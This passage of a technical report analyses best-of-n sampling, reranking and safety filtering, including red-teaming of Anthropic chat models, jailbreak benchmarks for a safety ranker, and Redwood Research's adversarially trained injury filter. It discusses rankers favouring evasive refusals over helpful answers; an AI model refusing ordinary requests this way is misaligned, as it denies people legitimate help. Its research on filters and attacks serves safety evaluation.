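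Under the Mallows model, each additional acceptable candidate pushes the unacceptable ones one place further down the list, and the chance of picking one of them shrinks by another factor of q. In the counterexample, by contrast, the bottom 30% of the list keeps roughly the same share of the probability at any length. Farinhas and colleagues also analyse an intermediate case, the Zipf-Mandelbrot reranker, which picks the j-th best candidate with probability proportional to (a + j)^(−z), where a and z are constants. Its tail is heavier than the Mallows tail, but they prove that its error still goes to zero if z is greater than 1, though more slowly than under the Mallows model.

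A safety filter that accepts a fixed share of bad responses belongs with the counterexample. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, works out the success rate for a system that returns a random accepted candidate. Let the filter accept acceptable responses with probability T and unacceptable ones with probability F. As n grows, the chance of returning an acceptable response rises towards

Tp / (Tp + F(1 − p)),

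which is simply the share of accepted responses that deserve it. With p = 0.7, T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, the limit is about 95.5%, and no number of candidates gets past it. On short lists the filter's mistakes matter less. Iyengar shows that false acceptances cost at most nF, so a filter with F = 0.1% loses no more than 1.6 percentage points on a list of 16.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had already found this kind of cap for programs checked by unit tests. When they penalized wrong programs that passed the tests, the best number of attempts was often below 10.

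### Why varied difficulty turns an exponential into a power law

As the two-group example showed, using a single e for every prompt underestimates the miss rate. Iyengar gives a real example from MATH, a set of competition problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solves the average problem 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. The measured solve rates imply 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

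Farinhas and colleagues describe this as dependence between candidates, because responses to one prompt share its difficulty and so tend to succeed or fail together. They model it by giving each prompt its own failure chance t, drawn from a Beta distribution, whose density between 0 and 1 is proportional to t^(α−1) × (1 − t)^(β−1). The average failure chance is α/(α + β), and a small β puts more prompts near t = 1, where nearly every draw fails. The miss rate can then be calculated from how often each new draw fails on the prompts that are still unsolved.

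1. The first draw fails on a share α/(α + β) of the prompts.
2. The prompts that remain are harder than average. By Bayes' rule, their failure chances follow another Beta distribution, with α + 1 in place of α, so the second draw fails on (α + 1)/(α + β + 1) of them.
3. In general the i-th draw fails on a share (α + i − 1)/(α + β + i − 1) of what is left, which equals 1 − β/(α + β + i − 1).
4. The miss rate is the product of the first n of these shares. Its logarithm is roughly −β times the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which grows like log n. The miss rate therefore falls in proportion to n^(−β).

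If all prompts were equally difficult, every factor in the product would be the same and the miss rate would fall exponentially. Here the factors gradually rise towards 1, because each round removes the easier prompts and leaves the harder ones. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) derives the same power law from the same assumption.

The exact shape of the Beta curve matters little, because for large n only the hardest prompts determine how fast the miss rate falls. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that it falls like n^(−b) if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of prompts near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1). According to *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), if the starting distribution has such a tail, the difficulties of the unsolved problems drift towards a Beta distribution as more samples are drawn.

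### Tests on code and medical translation

Farinhas and colleagues fitted these curves on one part of their data and checked them on the rest. For code, they sampled 200 programs from DeepSeek-Coder 7B for each of 400 short Python problems. The reranker ran the programs on one test input and took a majority vote over the outputs. A program counted as unacceptable if it failed any of three tests.

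The fit for a perfect reranker gave α = 0.1 and β = 0.309. With those values, a single program fails 24% of the time, and the miss rate is about 9.7% with 16 programs and about 4.4% with 200. If all problems were equally difficult, the miss rate would be below one in a billion with 16 programs. An exponent of 0.309 means that doubling the number of programs removes about a fifth of the misses, and that halving the misses requires more than nine times as many programs.

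The translation test used English sentences about COVID-19, with 50 translations of each into Portuguese, Spanish and Russian. β was 0.46, so halving the predicted miss rate takes about four and a half times as many candidates. The predicted rate falls from 18% for one translation to about 2.8% for 50. A translation counted as unacceptable if it scored below 0.85 on COMET-22, an automatic quality metric, and nobody graded the translations by hand. One of the two rerankers also used COMET-22, to pick the translation that agreed best with the others. It beat the other reranker, but some of that advantage may come from using the same metric as the labels.

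Farinhas and colleagues call the fits reasonable but imperfect, and for code the perfect-reranker curve was visibly off. For majority voting and the second translation reranker, the fitted Zipf-Mandelbrot exponent z is about 1.001, barely above the 1 that the theorem's guarantee requires. At that value, the predicted error flattens out well above zero for any list of practical length.

### Repeated sampling on a large scale

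Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, pushed n much further, to 10,000 answers per problem. They reported oracle scores as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Drawing k answers once and looking would give a noisy estimate. The usual method is to draw a larger number N, count the C correct ones, and compute how often a random k of the N would include at least one of them:

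pass@k = 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k).

With 2 correct answers out of 20, pass@5 is 1 − 8,568/15,504, or about 45%. Putting the observed 10% into 1 − (1 − p)^5 gives 41%, but this method underestimates pass@5 on average.

On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, an open model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250, when the best single-attempt system solved 43%. GPT-5.4 nano has since exceeded those levels in a single attempt on the related SWE-bench Verified, but the contrast between the oracle and real selectors has lasted. On MATH, the oracle score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, the best improvement from majority voting or a reward model was from 40.5% to 41.4%. A majority vote returns the most common answer, so it cannot select a correct answer that appears only three times in 10,000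 samples.

### Blind spots and the floor under the miss rate

A Beta distribution puts no prompts at exactly p = 0, so under that model the miss rate always reaches zero in the end. Sunkaraneni and colleagues drop the assumption. Their "oracle miss" lemma splits the miss rate into two parts:

miss rate = B + R(n),

where B is the share of prompts that are blind spots, and R(n) is the contribution of all the others, the average of (1 − p)^n over them. R(n) shrinks to nothing as n grows, and B stays where it is.

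As Brown and colleagues note, a model that gives every possible text some probability technically has no blind spots. Common sampling settings can make p exactly zero by cutting off the least probable words, but a p of one in a billion is just as bad in practice. Brown and colleagues tried eight Pythia models on competitive programming problems, and none of the models solved any of them, even with 10,000 attempts at each. The value of p on any given problem was therefore probably below 0.03%, but not necessarily zero.

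The same difficulty affects newer results. With GPT-5.4 nano on SWE-bench Verified, going from 8 attempts to 16 raised the oracle score by only 0.2 points, or one more task. Under the exponent fitted for the Python problems, that doubling would have cut the misses from 21% to about 17%. The small gain looks like a floor, but Sunkaraneni and colleagues say that a plateau gives only an upper limit on B. Some of the remaining tasks may have a very small p.

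A second generator can help with prompts that the first never solves, but only if it does better on those prompts, and often it doesn't. The solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, which were made by different companies, had a correlation of 0.80 across the MATH problems in Iyengar's data.

The miss rate also depends on how the generator is trained. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare a model with a reference distribution that contains good answers. They measure the share of the reference distribution made up of responses that the model is at least N times less likely to produce. They prove that keeping this share small is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to work when the reward is correct. In a graph-reasoning experiment, this share sometimes grew during training while the model's average fit to the data, the usual measure of progress, kept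 improving. For large N, the share also predicted pass@N better than average fit did. A developer who picks the version with the best average fit may therefore pick one with a higher miss rate.

### How much of the gap a selector recovers

To compare selectors across tasks, Sunkaraneni and colleagues use oracle-gap recovery, the same measure as in the last column of Huang's table:

recovery = (system score − single-attempt score) / (oracle score − single-attempt score).

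The selector has two stages. First, language models called critics evaluate candidates one at a time and reject the bad ones. Then comparators evaluate the remaining candidates in pairs.

| Task | One attempt | Selector | Oracle | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 8 attempts | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 78% |
| MATH, two hardest levels | 48.8% | 71.2% | 75.0% | 85% |
| miniF2F-hard, formal proofs | 19.5% | 25.0% | 32.3% | 43% |

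The gain on formal proofs was not statistically significant (p = 0.064). Recovery rose from 24% to 40% in the experiment that used a different generator and gave the judge access to the code repository.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues also prove that having many good candidates doesn't by itself help a judge choose among them. If exactly one of 100 possible answers is bad and the judge has no information about which, any single draw is good 99% of the time, and the judge cannot improve on that however many answers it sees. But if the judge has even a slight edge, repeated votes can amplify it. If a comparator prefers the better of two candidates with probability 1/2 + σ, the chance that a majority of r independent votes gets the pair wrong is at most exp(−2rσ²). In the repository experiment σ was 0.09, so it takes nearly 300 votes to bring the bound below 1%.

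Extra votes added little in practice. One vote per pair gave 75.5% on SWE-bench, three gave 76.2%, and further judging added almost nothing. A likely reason, offered by Iyengar, is that judges make the same mistakes rather than independent ones. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote makes such answers more certain to pass. Suppose that replacing one judge with a majority vote raises the acceptance rate from 90% to 95% for correct answers and from 20% to 25% for wrong ones. If half the candidates are correct, the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 82% to 79%. Extra judges lower this share whenever they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. The judges that Iyengar tested met that condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

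### When selection is the bottleneck

Misses caused most of the remaining failures on SWE-bench. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) reports nearly the opposite for legal work. The paper's system reads the documents for a company acquisition or a contract and writes a checklist for grading a lawyer's analysis of them. It generates several hundred possible criteria per task and returns the best 60 or so, chosen without seeing the experts' checklist.

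The full pool contained 87.6% of the experts' criteria. The system's top 60 contained 34.9%, although 60 criteria chosen with knowledge of the experts' list were enough to reach the full 87.6%. The top 200 contained 72.2%. Much of the shortfall comes from the selection rule, which favoured criteria that resembled many others in the pool and so tended to choose near-duplicates. The size of the gap is provisional because the result comes from only four test tasks, and a language model decided whether two criteria matched, with no human check.

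In the same study, searching the documents in a new way, for example clause by clause through the contracts, raised the ceiling by adding 6 to 10 percentage points to the pool's coverage. More output from the existing searches added at most 1.5 points.

A judge can also choose badly even when its scores correlate reasonably well with reference scores. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 chat prompts on a scale of 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would accept. Yet choosing the top-scored response recovered only 21% of what a perfect choice would have gained over a random one.

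Most of that correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts get good responses from every system and others get poor ones, so a judge that detects this difference will agree with the reference overall. But best-of-n only compares responses to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and the judge used only about 20 distinct scores, so two responses to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. Landesberg gives the example of a prompt with four candidates whose true scores are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge scores all four the same, the choice is random and the average true score is 0.74.

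On a sample of 500 of the prompts, Landesberg found the same pattern with five judges, all of them since overtaken by newer models:

| Judge | Correlation overall | Within a prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

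Ties become more common as lists grow. On GSM-Plus, a set of school maths problems, Sunkaraneni and colleagues found that ties for the critics' top score rose from 56% to 93% as the list went from two candidates to eight. Comparing candidates in pairs avoided this and recovered 77% to 80% of the gap at every length. Landesberg's evidence on pairwise judging is more mixed. With two candidates, it raised recovery from 21% to 61%, though the test included some very easy pairs. In a stricter test with four candidates and a fixed budget, pairwise judging did worse than scoring each candidate individually.

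Easy candidates generally make a judge look more accurate than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to each list, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67%, but the judge was no better at telling good responses apart. An evaluation that mixes blatant violations with borderline ones could overstate a safety filter's performance in the same way.

### Errors in measured oracle scores

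Recovery figures assume the oracle score is correct, but it can also be wrong, for example when lucky guesses inflate it. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions has a pass@16 of 99%. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) warns that a single lucky answer earns full credit when k is large, and *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) limits k to 32 for this reason.

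A model is less likely to reach a correct answer by luck when the answer is hard to guess. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to school maths problems and found it sound over 90% of the time. Even on the problems that the model rarely solved, 11 of 15 solutions were sound, and three of the other four were for a problem with a wrong answer key.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) defines a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an answer only if the reasoning is also correct. Checking the reasoning takes another judge, and *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) found that the judges' verdicts hardly changed when researchers planted errors in the steps. The judges mostly checked whether the reasoning agreed with the final answer. If a system only has to return a good response,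 one reached through faulty reasoning still counts, so the stricter measure does not lower the ceiling. But a judge that reads the reasoning will have trouble recognizing that such a response is good.

Faulty labels are more serious, particularly when the faults are systematic. *QEncodeBench* (2026) tests whether models can write certain quantum circuits. A common way to check a circuit is to feed it plain strings of zeros and ones, but these circuits change only the phase of a quantum state, which has no visible effect on such inputs. For one model, 27.7% of the circuits passed these tests, and every one that passed was wrong. Increasing the number of tests from 16 to 64 made no difference. Four more suitable tests cut the rate of false passes to 1.2% or less.

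Labels can also mark correct answers as wrong. Of 122 competitive programming problems that Brown and colleagues checked, 35 had test suites that rejected at least one solution known to be correct. The only school maths problem that Llama-3-70B-Instruct appeared unable to solve, failing all 10,000 attempts, was the one with the wrong answer key.

The last source of error is sampling noise, which arises when an oracle chooses between estimated success rates. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, trained five copies of one model that differed only in the random seed, and drew 16 answers from each copy to each of 240 geometry problems. They counted a problem as covered if a copy solved it at least 10% of the time. An oracle that picked the best copy for each problem appeared to raise coverage by 11.3 percentage points over the best single copy, as if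 the copies had different specialities.

Randomly shuffling the right and wrong answers to each problem among the five copies erases any real speciality, but the gap was still 9.6 points on average after shuffling. When half of the answers were used to choose the copy and the other half to score it, the gap was about 2 points. A small real advantage is still possible, since the test would often miss one of that size.

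If an oracle picks the best of n responses using graded scores, and each score is the response's true value plus a random error, the highest score tends to belong to a response with a favourable error and so overstates its value. Reliable pass-or-fail labels avoid this bias. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, prove that for M candidates with independent errors, the bias is at most √((M − 1)/(2M)) times the square root of the summed error variances. For 16 candidates whose errors each have a standard deviation of one point, the bound is 2.7 points. Scoring the winner again with fresh labels removes the bias.

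## Chat models that filter and rank: LaMDA, Anthropic's rejection sampling and Safety Representation Ranking

The published results for the three chat systems in this section put some limits on where the oracle ceiling could be, although none of them include an oracle score.

### LaMDA: remove the unsafe candidates and rank the rest

LaMDA was a family of Google dialogue models with 2 billion, 8 billion and 137 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, describe an early version of the full pipeline:

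1. The model writes several candidate replies.
2. For each one, the same model estimates the probability that people would rate it safe, sensible, specific and interesting.
3. The system discards every candidate whose safety estimate falls below a threshold.
4. It ranks the rest by 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting) and returns the top one.

A reply is sensible if it fits the conversation and doesn't contradict it, and specific if it isn't generic enough to suit almost any conversation. Scoring takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the reply while generating it and only has to process a few more word fragments to rate it.

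The specificity term helps specific answers outrank evasive ones. Thoppilan and colleagues mention a bot that scores 70% for sensibleness with only two replies, "I don't know" for questions and "Ok" for everything else. Suppose such a reply gets 0.95 for sensible, 0.10 for specific and 0.05 for interesting. With sensibleness weighted three times as heavily as the other two, its total is 3.00. A proper answer with 0.85, 0.80 and 0.20 gets 3.55 and ranks higher, provided it passed the safety filter.

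The LaMDA paper gives a number of candidates only for the baseline, a pre-trained model that sampled 16 replies and returned the one with the best score for probability and length. Google's blog post by Cheng and Thoppilan (2022), also titled *LaMDA*, mentions only "several candidate responses" for the finished pipeline. Neither the paper nor the post covers the case where the filter removes every candidate.

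Human raters judged safety on 1,458 turns from conversations in which people had tried to provoke unsafe replies. They judged quality on 1,477 ordinary short dialogues. The table gives the percentage of the largest model's replies that had each property.

| Version | Safe | Sensible | Specific | Interesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained only | 88.0 | 80.2 | 49.8 | 15.8 |
| With safety filter and quality ranking | 94.6 | 92.8 | 77.1 | 23.2 |
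| With look-ups as well (the full LaMDA) | 95.2 | 92.3 | 79.0 | 25.7 |

Unsafe replies fell from 12% to 5.4% with the filter and ranking, but the filter may not account for the whole drop. Google also used the safety and quality classifiers to cut 2.5 million turns of training dialogue down to 800,000 good ones, and trained the generator on those. Cheng and Thoppilan say the purpose was to increase the density of high-quality candidates, which in this report's terms means raising p. The published scores therefore reflect both the better generator and the better selection.

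The second row is the fairest measure of the pipeline as a reranker. The full LaMDA can look facts up and rewrite its draft, so the oracle ceiling of the candidate list no longer applies.

The filter-and-rank version returned a safe reply on 94.6% of the test turns, so a perfect judge choosing from the same lists would have done at least as well. The miss rate for safety alone was therefore at most 5.4%, unless some of the safe replies were stock messages that the system used when a list was empty. The miss rate for acceptable responses could be much higher, but safety and quality were scored on different test sets, so there is no way to tell how many replies were both safe and good.

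Google's definition of safety also differs from the one used here. Under its rules, the model should avoid health and safety claims, including advice on how dangerous an activity is. On a strict reading, the model would break that rule by answering the bleach question correctly, but not by changing the subject.

### Anthropic: the two least harmful of 16

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) compared four kinds of chat model by having 324 paid testers try to get harmful responses from them. Each kind came in sizes of 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters.

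- The plain model saw one example conversation, which taught it the format.
- The prompted model saw 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
- The rejection-sampling model drew 16 responses from the prompted model, ranked them with a harmlessness model, and showed the tester the two least harmful.
- The RLHF model (reinforcement learning from human feedback) was a prompted model that Anthropic had trained further to write responses the harmlessness model scored highly.

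This form of rejection sampling has no minimum standard. It always keeps two of the 16 responses and discards the rest, however good or bad they are. Ganguli and colleagues tried only 16 responses, not larger or smaller sets.

All four kinds of model showed two responses per turn, and the tester picked the more harmful one. This is a harder test than ordinary best-of-n, because even a perfect ranking can succeed only if at least two candidates are acceptable. If 10% of draws are acceptable, a list of 16 contains at least one acceptable response about 81% of the time, but two or more only about 49%.

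The testers rated their own success from 0 to 4. By that measure, the rejection-sampling model was the hardest to provoke at every size, and the prompted model did no better than the plain one. The ratings showed no clear trend with model size.

The second measure was the harmlessness model's score for the worst response in each conversation. On this measure, the RLHF models improved with size and matched rejection sampling at 52 billion parameters, while the other three kinds stayed roughly flat. These scores favour rejection sampling and RLHF, because rejection sampling used the harmlessness model to choose responses and RLHF used it in training. The testers' ratings avoid that problem but are noisy. Three reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the conversations with the prompted and RLHF models, and agreement among the four raters (the tester and the three reviewers) was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect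 agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Neither method removed all harmful responses. In one published example, the rejection-sampling model answered a harmful request and began refusing only as the conversation got worse.

### How much of the result is evasion?

Ganguli and colleagues suspect that rejection sampling did well because its responses tended to be evasive. This is a qualitative impression, and they give no count of evasive responses, so it is unknown how much of the advantage evasion explains.

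There is a plausible mechanism, though, in how Anthropic collected the training data for its harmlessness scores. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and marked the more harmful of two responses. A reply such as "I can't answer that" was probably enough to score very well on these prompts. Models learned from this data what to avoid, but beyond the first turn it contained little guidance on excellent responses, such as explaining the harm and trying to talk the person out of it.

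Anthropic also trained the scoring model on comparisons of helpfulness, which should have discouraged evasion. But Bai and colleagues suggest that such models may first identify the type of prompt and then score the response accordingly. If so, the same model could give high scores to refusals on hostile prompts and to detailed answers on ordinary ones. On a question about US elections, their model scored a fluent answer with subtle errors much higher than an honest "I don't know".

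A reranker can't add refusals to the list, but it can make them far more common in the output. If 10% of draws are refusals and the ranking model always ranks refusals above other responses, a refusal will rank first in about 81% of lists of 16 responses.

A refusal is an acceptable response to a plainly malicious request, so finding one counts in the rejection-sampling model's favor. But the comparison did not measure helpfulness, so a model that refused everything would probably have won it. The result therefore provides little evidence about borderline requests. The same ranking might well place a dismissive reply above the correct answer to the bleach question.

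For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic later changed its instructions to crowdworkers, telling them to choose the more nuanced and open response over the more evasive one when two responses were similarly harmless. Under these instructions, the older RLHF model's harmlessness ratings fell late in its training, and the researchers suspect this was because it had become more evasive. They describe their new model as "virtually never evasive". An oracle score would also depend on the instructions, because they determine which candidate counts as the best.

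### A threshold can empty the list, but a ranking can't

If all 16 candidates for a prompt are harmful, a ranking like Anthropic's returns the least harmful one, so the response is still harmful. A threshold like LaMDA's can reject all 16. The system can then refuse or draw more candidates, as Redwood Research did with a filter for descriptions of injuries.

Filter errors weaken this protection. If the filter independently accepts each harmful response with probability 5%, at least one of 16 harmful responses gets through with probability 1 − 0.95^16, or about 56%, and the list is empty only 44% of the time. A threshold can also discard the only good candidate, which a ranking would have kept and might have put first.

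The two rules need different kinds of score. A ranking only has to compare responses to the same prompt, while a threshold needs a score that means the same thing for every prompt. LaMDA's classifier learned from individual ratings of safe or unsafe and estimates a probability, so a cutoff of 0.9, say, has a natural interpretation. Anthropic's model learned from comparisons. If it gives responses A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), its estimate of the probability that people prefer A is

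P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged. Training on comparisons therefore doesn't determine which score should separate harmless responses from harmful ones. A developer who wanted a cutoff would have to set it using separately labelled responses, and a cutoff set for one kind of prompt might not work for others.

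Thoppilan and colleagues suggest that different applications could use different thresholds. A stricter threshold lets through fewer unsafe replies but more often rejects every candidate, so the right setting depends partly on what the system does when none are left.

### Safety Representation Ranking

*Advancing LLM Safe Alignment with Safety Representation Ranking*, by Du, Wei and colleagues (2025), describes a reranker that scores candidates from a language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). The idea is that these may contain signs of danger that a classifier reading only the finished text would miss. The method, SRR for short, has four steps:

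1. Run the prompt and each candidate through the language model, and take the activations for the last word fragment from one of the earlier layers.
2. Compress these vectors and pass them together through a small neural network, which can compare each candidate with the prompt and with the other candidates.
3. Score each candidate by the cosine similarity between its output vector and the prompt's, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions.
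4. Return the candidate with the highest score.

The ranker has fewer than 5 million parameters, and the language models it was tested with have about 7 billion. During training, a softmax turns the ranker's scores for a list of candidates into probabilities that add up to 1. Training moves these probabilities towards a target of 1/k for each of the k safe candidates and 0 for each unsafe one.

The target is undefined for a list with no safe candidates, because 1/k is then 1/0. Du and colleagues put at least one safe and one unsafe response in every training list. The ranker therefore learned to compare the safety of candidates within a list, but had no training on lists where every candidate was unsafe. Like Anthropic's ranking, it places a candidate first even when all of them are unsafe.

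The main tests also used lists of one safe and one harmful answer, from which the ranker had to pick the safe one. Du and colleagues sampled the answers under prompts that encouraged either harmful compliance or refusal, then sorted them by keyword. Words such as "sorry" and "unable" marked an answer as safe, and words such as "sure" and "certainly" marked it as harmful.

The table shows how often each method picked the safe answer, averaged over three language models. The baseline is a reward model built on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

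| Set of harmful prompts | SRR | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 88.1% | 44.7% |
| SORRY-Bench | 87.9% | 54.9% |
| JailbreakBench | 90.3% | 62.5% |

Random choice would score 50%, so the baseline was weak. SRR's accuracy held up fairly well on prompts from a different benchmark, averaging between 77% and 86%, but was only 52.5% on a test of social bias. The keyword labels are a bigger concern, since most of the "safe" answers were presumably refusals. A ranker could score well with these labels by recognizing refusals, without being able to tell a safe, useful answer from a dangerous one.

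### Why these pairs can't reveal misses

Every test pair contained a safe answer, so the oracle score was 100% and the miss rate was zero by construction. In real use, some lists contain only safe candidates, some only harmful ones, and some a mixture. Any ranker succeeds on the first kind and fails on the second. Its overall success rate is therefore

success rate = a + m × c,

where a is the share of lists with only safe candidates, m is the share of mixed lists, and c is the ranker's accuracy on mixed lists. The pair test estimates c. It gives no information about the remaining share, 1 − a − m, which is the miss rate for safety.

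The share of lists with no safe candidate can matter more than c, the accuracy on mixed lists. Suppose c is 88% and half of all lists are mixed. The system succeeds 94% of the time if the other half contain only safe candidates, but 44% of the time if they contain only harmful ones.

Du and colleagues also ran SRR on responses from two of the models to jailbreak attacks. The table compares the percentage of safe results when the system returned the model's first choice and when it returned SRR's choice.

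| Prompts | Model | First choice | SRR's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Qwen | 82.52 | 83.22 |
| HarmBench | Mistral | 54.43 | 63.29 |
| SORRY-Bench | Qwen | 84.28 | 86.16 |
| SORRY-Bench | Mistral | 46.22 | 67.23 |
| JailbreakBench | Qwen | 16.25 | 38.75 |
| JailbreakBench | Mistral | 32.91 | 39.24 |

SRR helped in every case, though the gain for Qwen on HarmBench amounts to about one of the 150 test prompts. The paper reports no oracle score for these lists, so the 61% of failures that remained for Qwen on JailbreakBench could be misses, selection errors or both.

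Since a can't be negative, the formula implies that the oracle score a + m is at most the success rate divided by c. On the JailbreakBench pairs, the ranker for Qwen was 80% accurate. If it was equally accurate on the mixed lists in this test, the oracle score was at most 0.3875/0.80, or about 48%, and most of the failures were misses that no ranker could have prevented. But real candidates are probably harder to tell apart than answers sorted by keyword. If the ranker was only 50% accurate on the mixed lists, the oracle score could have been as high as 78%, and a better ranker might have doubled the number of safe responses.

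Du and colleagues acknowledge that SRR depends partly on the language model producing diverse candidates. They treat this as a minor limitation, but if Qwen's candidate lists did contain so few safe answers, it was the main obstacle on JailbreakBench.

Ranking by safety made little difference to accuracy on ordinary math problems. With ten candidates for each problem in the MATH benchmark, the answers SRR chose were correct 68.5% to 69.1% of the time, compared with 68.7% without it.

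### What each ceiling would require

| System | Published | Needed for the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Safety and quality of the returned replies, on separate test sets | The number of candidates, and safety and quality labels for every candidate on the same prompts |
| Anthropic's rejection sampling | The number of candidates, conversation transcripts, testers' ratings, and the lowest harmlessness score in each conversation | The 14 rejected responses at each turn, and human labels for all 16 |
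| SRR | Accuracy on pairs, and the share of safe responses under attack | The number of candidates in the attack test, and labels for every candidate |

The share of LaMDA's candidate lists that the filter emptied would also be useful. A high share would be a warning sign, although the share would not equal the miss rate, because a filter can reject good candidates and accept bad ones.

SRR's ceiling would be the easiest to measure now, because its language models are publicly available. Anyone could draw new candidates for the same prompts and have people label them. The other two systems used private models, and Anthropic did not release its harmlessness model.

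In a conversation, the candidates at each turn depend on what the user has already seen, so choosing a different first response would change every later list of candidates. Labelling all the original candidates would give a ceiling for each turn, given the conversation up to that point. To find the ceiling for a whole conversation, researchers would have to continue it from each possible choice, with a person or a simulated user replying each time.

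## Redwood Research's injury filter: sampling until a completion passes

A strict filter can reject every candidate in a fixed list. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, tested a system that instead samples candidates one at a time and returns the first one its safety filter accepts.

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) gave a system three sentences from a piece of fan fiction. The system had to add one more sentence (a completion) without introducing a new physical injury or making an existing one worse. Injuries included illness, death and anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. The choice of injuries was arbitrary. As a stand-in for a catastrophe, the researchers wanted something that hired labellers could recognize and small models could mostly avoid.

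The researchers' generator was GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which they had trained further on fan fiction. The filter, a model with 304 million parameters, read the prompt and the completion and estimated the probability of an injury. The researchers trained it on about 166,000 labelled examples, counting every "unsure" label as an injury to make it cautious. They trained three more versions after replacing some of the ordinary examples with adversarial ones, which people had designed to fool earlier versions.

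The system has no ranking model. It returns a random draw from the completions the filter accepts, so the quality of its output depends on the generator and on how many good completions the filter rejects.

### Choosing the threshold

Ziegler and colleagues measured that loss by having people compare filtered and unfiltered completions of the same prompt. Quality is the share of comparisons that the filtered completion wins, counting a tie as half a win, so 50% means no loss. They chose the strictest threshold that kept the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for quality above 48%. The resulting thresholds were between 0.17% and 0.21%, so the filter rejected any sentence whose estimated chance of an injury was about 0.2% or higher.

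To avoid new ratings for every possible threshold, they collected ratings once, on pairs of unfiltered completions, and calculated how each threshold would have performed. This only works for a prompt if some of its completions pass, so they used the miss-rate formula in reverse. If the filter accepts a share a of a prompt's completions, then n draws have a 90% chance of including an accepted one when

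n = log(0.1) / log(1 − a).

For a = 0.15, n is about 14. They collected at least 4 and at most 100 pairs per prompt.

The table shows how the four filters performed at their chosen thresholds. The first three columns of results come from about 100,000 random completions, of which 2,447 described an injury. The last two come from a separate test on 5,000 prompts.

| Filter's training data | Injurious completions accepted | Harmless completions rejected | Estimated injury rate after filtering | Quality | Prompts with nothing accepted in 100 attempts |
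|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples only | 2 | 25.5% | 0.003% | 49.3% | 4 |
| One kind of adversarial example added | 3 | 27.0% | 0.005% | 49.6% | 3 |
| Two kinds added | 2 | 27.8% | 0.003% | 49.2% | 9 |
| Three kinds added | 2 | 24.5% | 0.002% | 49.4% | 13 |

Without a filter, 2.4% of completions described an injury, so even the basic filter lowered the rate by a factor of about 800. The differences between the filters' injury rates are too small to interpret because each filter made only two or three mistakes. The four filters made only four distinct mistakes, and the researchers judged just one to be a clear injury. In another, a character remarks that someone "didn't look so good" the last time they met.

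Raters did not have to judge all 5,000 comparisons, because Ziegler and colleagues recorded a tie whenever the filter would have accepted the unfiltered completion too. In those cases both sentences are random draws from the same accepted set, so neither has an advantage. The whole loss of quality therefore comes from the roughly 30% of cases where the filter would have rejected the unfiltered completion. An overall score of 49.3% implies that the filtered completion won about 48% of those.

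If 100 attempts produced no accepted completion, the system returned an empty one, which the researchers counted as a loss. Thirteen empty results in 5,000 lower the quality score by only 0.13 points, although 13 users would have received nothing.

The strict threshold reduced quality so little partly because the task was easy to satisfy. In an interview with Filan (2022), *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler agreed that a story can go in many directions, so rejecting some of them does little harm. He expected quality to drop more on tasks with less freedom. On the bleach question, for example, a filter this strict might reject a correct answer for mentioning toxic gas.

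### Why sampling meets more rejections

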